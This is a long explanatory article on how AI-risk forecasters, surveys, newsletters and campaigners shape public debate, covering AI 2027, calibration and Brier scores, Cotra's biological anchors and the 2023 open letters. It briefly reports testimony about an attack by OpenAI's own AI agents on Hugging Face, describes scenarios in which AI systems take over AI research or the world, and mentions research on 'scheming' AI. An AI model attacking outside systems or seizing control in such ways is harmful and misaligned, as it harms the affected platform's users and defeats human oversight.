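# AI forecasters, newsletters and commentators, and their influence on the debate about AI risk

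## Who takes part in the public debate on AI risk, and how forecasts are expressed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, in which AI systems take over AI research by the middle of 2027. On 15 May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on his podcast, in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). JD Vance, the Vice President of the United States, also talked to Douthat about AI and said he had read *AI 2027*. Catholic News Agency (2025) covered the conversation on 21 May.

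The public debate on AI risk is about whether and when advanced AI could do serious harm, and what governments should do about it. Small nonprofits, individual writers and podcast hosts supply much of its material. Many belong to the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its members often have roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to send money and effort where they do the most good) or in online forums about rational thinking. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and bad labour conditions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though forecasters set different thresholds for it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly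 all intellectual tasks.

### The participants

Forecasting groups estimate when a named AI capability will arrive and what may follow. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Kokotajlo leads, publishes timelines, which are forecasts of arrival dates, usually given as a probability for each year. It also publishes scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which describe one possible future with dates and enough detail for readers to check. It writes for researchers, officials and the press. Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead pools probabilities that members of the public submit on posted questions.

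Forecasting and advocacy are closely linked in this debate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that their scenario was not a recommendation. Fifteen months later, the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the major powers, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo still described the goal in Semafor's *View* as careful analysis rather than persuasion.

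METR and Epoch AI, both research nonprofits, provide a good deal of data to forecasters, AI companies and government staff. METR measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI tracks results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. METR also investigates accidents, on the terms the companies allow. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) complained that METR got only six days on site to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

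Expert panels and surveys ask many people the same questions, for readers who want the view of a field rather than of one group. The research organisation AI Impacts surveys scientists who have published AI research, and in 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, 15% of those it approached. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends this response rate by comparing it with the 4% that another survey of researchers got, and describes the steps the organisers took to try to stop people with strong opinions from dominating the answers.

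Newsletters and podcasts carry this work to larger audiences, and their makers sometimes contribute to it. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style and then announced it to his subscribers in *Introducing AI 2027*. There he said he was going on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, hoping that his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo. Transformer is a weekly briefing for people who follow AI policy closely. Slow Boring covers politics in general, and its *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* urged policy specialists to put more effort into helping politicians think the subject through.

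Think tanks write proposals for officials and legislative staff. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would have little downside even if AI never automates AI research. They work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but reached many readers through Noahpinion, an economics newsletter. They remain unsure whether a deliberate slowdown would do more good than harm.

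Campaign groups want a law passed or stopped, or a candidate elected. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation whose concerns are close to those of the AI ethics community, lobbies Congress and state legislatures about harms that have already happened. *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026) cites Meta's decision to let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, and a school security system that mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. AI investors and AI safety donors also fund super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists six factions in AI politics, three of which put large sums into the 2026 midterms.

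The critics have little in common. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist with his own newsletter, called *AI 2027* a "scary and vivid manifesto". The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in the New York Times that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders reflects the habits of a subculture rather than any special evidence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no cause for panic. Singal replies in *Will AI Kill You?* that Huang has more reason than anyone to calm people down. But AI companies and their employees also pay for part of the safety campaign, as Gage records, so people on both sides have a financial interest. A contributor to Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* objected to the form of the warnings, and wished that the *AI 2027* team had simply listed what drives AI progress and what people could do to change its direction.

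### From a technical post to a bill

A claim about AI typically starts in a technical post, with definitions, ranges and caveats. A newsletter writer or podcaster picks it up, and then a newspaper journalist does. A legislator's aide reads or hears one or more of these versions and may use the claim in a briefing, a hearing or the text of a bill.

Many claims bypass some intermediaries. Kokotajlo spoke directly to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and included his caveats, saying that it was unclear when companies would automate AI research and that his personal guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Information also passes from policymakers to newsletters. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to hire outside auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet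 may not get far* reported a Trahan aide's statement that the final version would oblige companies to do what the auditors judged necessary, but added "if true". The draft did not yet include that requirement.

Forecasts seem to lose the most nuance in newspapers, both in headlines and when one outlet retells another's story. In January 2026 several papers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, described a scenario, *AI 2027*, that "envisions" a superintelligence destroying humanity if development goes unchecked. TechCentral.ie wrote that the scenario had "predicted" this, although humanity survives in one of its two endings.

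In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected to news coverage implying that it had been confident in the year 2027, which it says it never was, and named the outlets responsible. In a comment on a forum copy of the post, the forecasters added that they had written to every outlet and that only one had replied, denying any error. The forecasters bear some of the blame, since they put a single year in the title of *AI 2027* and, by their own admission, did not display their other figures prominently.

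Writers also omit qualifications earlier. Fist and colleagues wrote in their newsletter post that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cybersecurity, but did not name the measure in that sentence. The figures probably refer to time horizons, in which case a reader would need to know which tasks and what success rate they are based on. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus wrote that Vance "claims to have read" the scenario, but the subtitle above left out the word "claims".

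Reports of forecasts can also make them sound less alarming than they are. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey gave a bad outcome a "non-zero" chance, when the threshold in the results was 5%. Even a hedged sentence can mislead. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), written for a government readership, ran under a headline in which superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is the early end of someone's range, given without its probability. These few cases cannot show how common such distortions are.

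### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast that anyone can check needs an event, a date and a probability. The event matters as much as the probability. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, a 50% chance only by 2116.

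Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. Calibration is a weak test on its own, because a person who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of the questions resolve "yes", even though those answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

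The Brier score also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose that two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
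|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system pass a named test by June? | Yes (1) | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will a named company release a new model by September? | Yes (1) | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will Congress pass an AI bill by December? | No (0) | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | | 0.272 |

Ben came closer than Anna on two of the three questions, but he was confident and wrong on the other, which made his overall score worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. If Congress had passed the bill, Ben would have scored 0.005 and Anna 0.203, so three questions are very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

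Even a forecaster's long record on short-range questions may not settle the dispute over when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, but neither forecast logically implies the other. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, they differ crucially on how much benchmark results reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Both could therefore predict next year's benchmark results accurately and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

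### Median and modal years

The median year is the one by which half the probability has accumulated. The modal year is the single most likely one. They coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines usually have a long tail of later dates. Here is an invented example:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
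| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| Later (spread thinly over many years) or never | 38% | 100% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI milestone will arrive in 2027, more than for any other year, and has a median of 2029. A journalist who reports the most likely year in spring and the median in winter will announce a two-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

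Some articles in January 2026 measured the change in Kokotajlo's AGI forecast from the modal year of 2027, which made the shift look bigger than it was. His median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's own record.

A scenario is harder to judge than a single forecast because it combines many guesses. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely on the main points, then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely. Ten independent details with a 70% chance each will all come true less than 3% of the time. Critics can therefore score a scenario's dated claims separately, but it makes little sense to call the whole scenario right or wrong. Kokotajlo defends the format by arguing that people often discover their expectations were incoherent when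 they write them out in full.

### Why nobody can score p(doom)

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most such figures carry no deadline, so no date ever arrives on which to mark them. The event could also happen only once, which rules out any check on calibration. Suppose one person says 5%, another says 50%, and humanity survives to some agreed date. The Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.25, and the lower figure wins. It would win however large the danger had been, and if the catastrophe is extinction, the outcome that favours the higher figure leaves nobody to do the sum.

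Definitions of the term differ as well. Singal explains it to general readers as the chance that machines will doom our species. AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of that framing. Someone could put 1% on extinction and 20% on a permanent loss of human control, so their answer depends on the wording of the question. It also depends on their assumptions about whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether governments will step in.

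Kevin Frazier, who hosted *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), thought that swapping p(doom) figures "doesn't do anything for anyone". That goes a little far, since a person at 1% and a person at 50% will probably want different laws, and comparing figures at least lets them discover this quickly. Kokotajlo said under the forum copy of the timelines post that he does not follow his own p(doom) closely. He thought that bad news about governance and good news about technical research had roughly cancelled out.

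### Three kinds of influence

Readership is the easiest kind of influence to claim. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a podcast episode about the AI Futures Project's later work, describe *AI 2027* as "read by millions", including Vance. Visitor counts and a politician's own word can support such a claim, but they are not evidence of what readers thought afterwards.

Showing that a publication changed minds requires evidence of people's opinions before and after it appeared, and some reason to attribute the change to the publication rather than to that month's news. People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are of limited help. For example, in February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 and said an argument by two colleagues had convinced him, but added that he had probably found it convincing because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

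Changing a decision means that a vote, an order or a clause in a bill came out differently than it otherwise would have. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contains audits that many AI safety advocates want, but its transparency rules resemble state laws that already existed, and Transformer judged that the advocates would not decide the bill's fate. It is also hard to tell what changed an election result. Gage reports that two populist groups opposed candidates over AI in the 2026 general election and that all of those candidates lost, but she warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than forty House seats. Leading the Future, the committee network that AI investors fund, lost all three of its competitive general-election races that autumn, though its money may still have had an effect.

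## 2000 to 2021: online forums, expert surveys and forecasting platforms form a community

In 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hardly any academics worked on the dangers of advanced AI. People who worried about these dangers found one another on mailing lists about future technology, and in 2001 Yudkowsky started one called SL4. He then wrote hundreds of essays about reasoning and AI for a blog. In 2009 these became the founding material of LessWrong, a forum where members could publish their own posts. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's leading alignment researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, which include a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field.

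A few established academics also took up the subject. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues avoided the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

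Effective altruists came to AI risk by asking how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, which started in Oxford in 2011, advised graduates on which jobs would help the world most, and later ranked AI risk near the top of its list of problems. The Effective Altruism Forum opened in 2014. A student could now read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, take a job at an AI company or a nonprofit, and post research on the same forum for other students to read.

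Members of the community have criticised this system too. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained that 80,000 Hours and similar outlets give researchers and academics more attention than people who start organisations. Another worry is that recruitment becomes an end in itself. *Now What*, a LessWrong post, compares a common argument for recruiting to a pyramid scheme. Bringing in two people like yourself seems to do more good than working alone, but if everybody reasons this way, nobody does the work.

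Large donations arrived in the mid-2010s. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on to researchers as grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, committed about $5.5 million to Russell's centre in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in the field. Its view of when advanced AI would arrive therefore mattered a good deal to anyone seeking a grant.

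### Votes and reputation

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the total, called karma, helps determine how prominently a post appears. Authors also accumulate karma from votes on their writing, and members with more karma cast heavier votes. The Effective Altruism Forum uses the same software. A post that appeals to long-standing members therefore appears more prominently than one that appeals to newcomers, and its author gains more influence over which posts others see.

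The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, also requires applicants to earn "significant trust" from existing members. The site suggests doing so by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A prolific amateur could therefore have more standing there than a professor who publishes only at conferences.

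Voting can favor interesting posts over accurate ones. On a mirror of LessWrong, the post announcing *AI 2027* has 697 points, while one that graded Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts has 79. A new scenario would probably attract more readers than a review of old forecasts under any voting system, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of LessWrong's rules. Still, a writer who wanted points would have had more reason to make forecasts than to check them.

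The forums had advantages over journals. Comments arrived within hours, anyone could read them, and a stranger could correct a well-known author in public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also largely avoid this delay by posting papers online before peer review, and their colleagues have often seen the main results on Twitter before the conference takes place.

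### How outsiders judged the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined these institutions in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They treated the people involved as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and studied how it forms and sustains itself. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy hosted a talk on the project and on companion research into how alignment researchers do their daily work.

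The study is a qualitative analysis of four kinds of activity. Online community-building, through forums and career advice, brings people in and gives them a common vocabulary. Forecasting supplies dates and probabilities that make the problem feel urgent. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems that others can work on. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that members consider important. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who move into AI companies, universities and policy organisations give the community a lasting voice in the global debate. They also stress the role of money, particularly the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed in 2022 before his company went bankrupt.

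Their account of how the activities reinforce one another is convincing, and the history of Open Philanthropy's own forecast, described below, fits it well. The claim about influence is harder to establish, because the fact that someone works in a government office does not show that they changed any decision. Ahmed and colleagues also describe one community in depth and largely leave out others, such as the AI ethics community. Without a comparison, their study cannot show whether this network is unusually close-knit or influential for its size.

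When a LessWrong member posted the paper's abstract and introduction, the discussion was short and mostly about presentation. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and could not work out its main point. Another suggested breaking up long abstracts. Nobody in the thread disputed the four mechanisms or the suggestion that the community's morals and its claims to knowledge had become hard to separate.

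The criticism in Transformer, a newsletter much closer to the community, went further. A few funders with ties to effective altruism pay for most of the field's training programmes and nonprofits. The staff of these organisations often share offices, friends and homes with researchers and employees of AI companies. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The newsletter argued that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth. It cited researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI systems, which pursue hidden goals, with experiments on ape language about fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into what they saw.

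Part of the defence is historical, since this community worked on the problem almost alone for close to a decade and its members naturally came to know and hire each other. But Krueger has also described habits that its members chose. When he asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

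In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed explicit rules for research in the field. He argues that showing an AI system will never do something terrible takes much stronger evidence than showing it can do something, because a system that passes 99.9% of tests may still fail catastrophically in the remainder. His code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty, and a scoring scheme that funders, laboratories and conferences could apply. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details under a four-level disclosure scheme. Navaie says outsiders could more easily check a paper that follows the code, but he does not claim that such a paper proves any system safe.

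In a pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. He had no matching sample from mainstream machine learning, where independent replication may be just as rare.

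### Asking experts and pooling guesses

AI Impacts, which also came out of this community, surveyed researchers outside it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the previous year, and 352 replied, about one in five. Each gave several points on a probability curve, such as the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the combined median for AI that could outperform people at all tasks was 2062, and warned that the result was highly sensitive to how the question was framed.

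Two differences in wording affected the answers. Some respondents had to name a year for each given probability, while others had to give a probability for each of several periods, such as the next twenty years. The second group tended to give later dates, although both versions measure the same belief. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a far bigger effect. As in the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines to take over every *task* long before every *occupation*, with a median of about 45 years away for tasks and 120 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so it makes little sense for the second milestone to come 75 years after the first. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question long enough to notice this.

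Metaculus, which opened in 2015, lets forecasters change their answers at any time and records how well they do. For a yes-or-no question, it publishes the weighted median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on newer ones. Several recent changes can therefore move the published figure a lot, while one extreme forecast has little effect. For example, if five people submit 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, in that order, the ordinary median is 30%. Metaculus's own formula is different, but the principle can be shown by weighting the forecasts from 1 for the oldest to 5 for the newest. The weights add up to 15, and counting up from the lowest forecast, the halfway point falls on the fourth, so the weighted median is 60%.

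For questions about dates, each forecaster submits a probability curve over possible years, and Metaculus averages the curves, again giving more weight to recent ones. In early 2022 its median for human-level AI was 2052. Averaging removes some individual errors but not shared ones, and Metaculus users read the same posts and reports as everybody else in the debate. One of those reports, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned from one of its employees, had also given 2052 as its estimate.

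### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled working on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020 and posting it on LessWrong that September. Her fiancé, Paul Christiano, who ran an alignment nonprofit, helped with it.

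Cotra reasoned that because human brains show general intelligence is possible, the computation a brain performs may indicate how much an equivalent AI needs. In a report, a colleague had estimated the brain's computation at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with a middle value of about 10¹⁵. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra assumed that engineers would be roughly ten times less efficient than nature, so the AI would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. Training it would take far more computation, but nobody knew how much more.

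She therefore used six "anchors", each a different estimate of what it took to train a human brain. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while a child grows up. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, and treats the average animal as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that an AI needs as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes. The other three use the scaling laws of existing neural networks and differ in their "horizon", which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change made the system better or worse. The horizon may be short for learning to write a good sentence and years long for learning to run a company.

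Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the central estimate for each:

| Anchor | Central estimate of training compute | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one person | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to about 17 minutes) | 10³² FLOP | 15% or 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% or 15% |
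| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | none given | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the long horizon 20% and the short horizon 15%, while Alexander gives them 15% and 20%. Both give the three network anchors a total of 65%.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a system that needed 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more money than exists. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

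A simplified calculation shows how these trends combine if both halvings take two and a half years and we ignore the limits Cotra put on technical progress. By 2040 each halving has happened eight times, which divides the cost by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and leaves about $153 billion. The budget has grown to about $181 billion, so 2040 is the first year anyone could pay for the system. Cotra's model compared cost and budget for every year and across the whole range of possible requirements. The probability for a given year is the share of that range a developer could afford by then. It came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

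The strangest parts of the model, such as the nematodes, have only a modest effect on its forecast. In the simplified version, the computation a developer can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by less than three years. An error in the growth rate, however, compounds every year. Alexander changed the weights and several growth assumptions to match his own views, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

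Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a long essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He thought that researchers would find new methods that made the comparison with brains irrelevant, and that AI would arrive sooner. A later LessWrong post, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, explained the dispute as a disagreement about Fermi estimation, which means multiplying rough guesses in the hope of getting within a factor of ten of the right answer. Cotra believed that this method works even when she is very uncertain about the world, and Yudkowsky did not. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained more narrowly that an elaborate model may depend on one or two numbers its author has thought little about. His example was algorithmic progress, where Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and acknowledged that she had done very little research.

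That number was badly wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander compared her assumptions with figures that John Crox had assembled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed. With smaller errors included, the effective computation behind the best AI systems grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 50,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

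With Crox's figures, a 2023 successor to Cotra's model gives a date of 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but her headline date was about twenty years too late. The conclusion about her method has good support, since growing computation did drive progress much as she expected. But transformative AI has not arrived, so the conclusion about her date rests on comparing her forecast with newer ones. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040.

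The episode supports both Transformer's complaint and the community's answer to it. A funder commissioned a forecast from its own employee, with help from the head of a nonprofit in the same small field, and many people in that field planned around the result. But the employee published her doubts along with her numbers. A blogger with no official role also did what peer review is supposed to do by publicly identifying the weak assumption, although people still used 2050 after his warning.

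### "What 2026 looks like"

Cotra's work also contributed to a very different kind of forecast. On 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote it for a workshop on such vignettes while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who later mocked the errors to produce an equally detailed account that they had written in 2021.

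Jonny Spicer graded it in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. These totals are the sums of his yearly figures, because his own total row contains an error. Seven of nine claims for 2022 were fully right, five of ten for 2023, and seven of sixteen for 2024. Collier (2026) went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their judgements with a few from Alexander and one based only on an election result.

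| Claim, with its year in the story | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | Right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2024) | Right, and among the most impressive in Spicer's view |
| Nobody trains substantially bigger models (2024) | Right according to Spicer; Collier notes that companies did train some |
| Enthusiasm fades and chatbot growth slows (2024) | Wrong |
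| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Wrong; the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | Right about the event, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Happened in late 2022, against people who did not know they faced an AI |
| Developers improve AI by letting it work longer before it answers (2025) | Right |
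| AI assistants become useful for serious work (2026) | Right, though game-playing companions did not catch on |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly (2026) | Too low; Kokotajlo now puts it in the billions |
| Chatbots stop flatly denying that they have feelings (2026) | Partly right |
| AI propaganda transforms politics (2024 to 2026) | Mostly wrong, though hard to measure |
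| The internet splits into separate ideological territories (2026) | Wrong |
| Kamala Harris wins the presidency (2024, in passing) | Wrong |

The technical claims were more accurate than the social and political ones, as Spicer also noticed. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology. Systems that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could write notes to themselves to reach better answers, and several of them could check each other's work. He thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Politics had no comparable sequence of steps. He had assumed that technology companies would keep pushing public debate to the left and that conservatives would build their own internet, but several of those companies then changed sides. He conceded that he had "basically missed this" on propaganda, although he still thinks the true effect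 could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he feared.

These evaluations are fairly rough. Spicer spent about an hour on his, relied mostly on intuition, and counted statements as vague as "the hype is building", which would be true of almost any year in AI. He changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, though Lifland did not check them all. Collier's review is an interview with Kokotajlo himself. Hardly anyone else wrote a similar story in 2021, so there is no rival forecast to compare with his, and people are more likely to revisit a forecast that looks accurate in hindsight. Even so, few readers in 2021 would have expected AI systems to do useful office work within five years, and that prediction was specific enough that it could have been proved wrong.

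Alexander was less cautious. He told his Astral Codex Ten subscribers that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions in the next paragraph. Kokotajlo advised Collier to give his record some weight, but not unlimited weight, when judging *AI 2027*, because the new scenario involves more technological changes than the old one did.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026 because he found the 2027 chapter difficult to write and published the rest without it. In a note he added later, he explained that AI systems take over the world in the unfinished draft of that chapter, and that his median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI had been about 2029 when he wrote the story. He suspected that many people who expected advanced AI to be twenty years away had found the story about right without seeing where it was heading.

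## 2023 and 2024: open letters, access to government and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. Until then, most people who knew the arguments about AI risk had gone looking for them. Now anyone could try an AI system at home and wonder what the next one would be like, although ChatGPT did not settle the old disputes about timelines. Editors and television producers needed somebody to explain what the chatbot could do and where the technology might lead, and the AI safety community had quotable people and twenty years of essays to draw on.

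### Three appeals in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Developers were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also proposed more ordinary measures, including watermarks for generated content and liability for harm.

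Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The institute had not checked the early signatures well, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to say that he had not signed.

No major developer paused. Musk had registered a new AI company that month, and he announced it in July. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, nevertheless considered the letter a success six months later, because people could now voice alarm about AI without breaking a taboo. He may be right, but the letter appeared within days of GPT-4, so their effects are hard to separate.

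Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track sales of advanced chips and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty, as they do other treaties, not individuals acting alone. On 30 March, a Fox News reporter put his prediction to the White House press secretary at a briefing, and people in the room laughed.

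The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, took the opposite approach. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first to sign was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to talk freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped to invent. Bengio also signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

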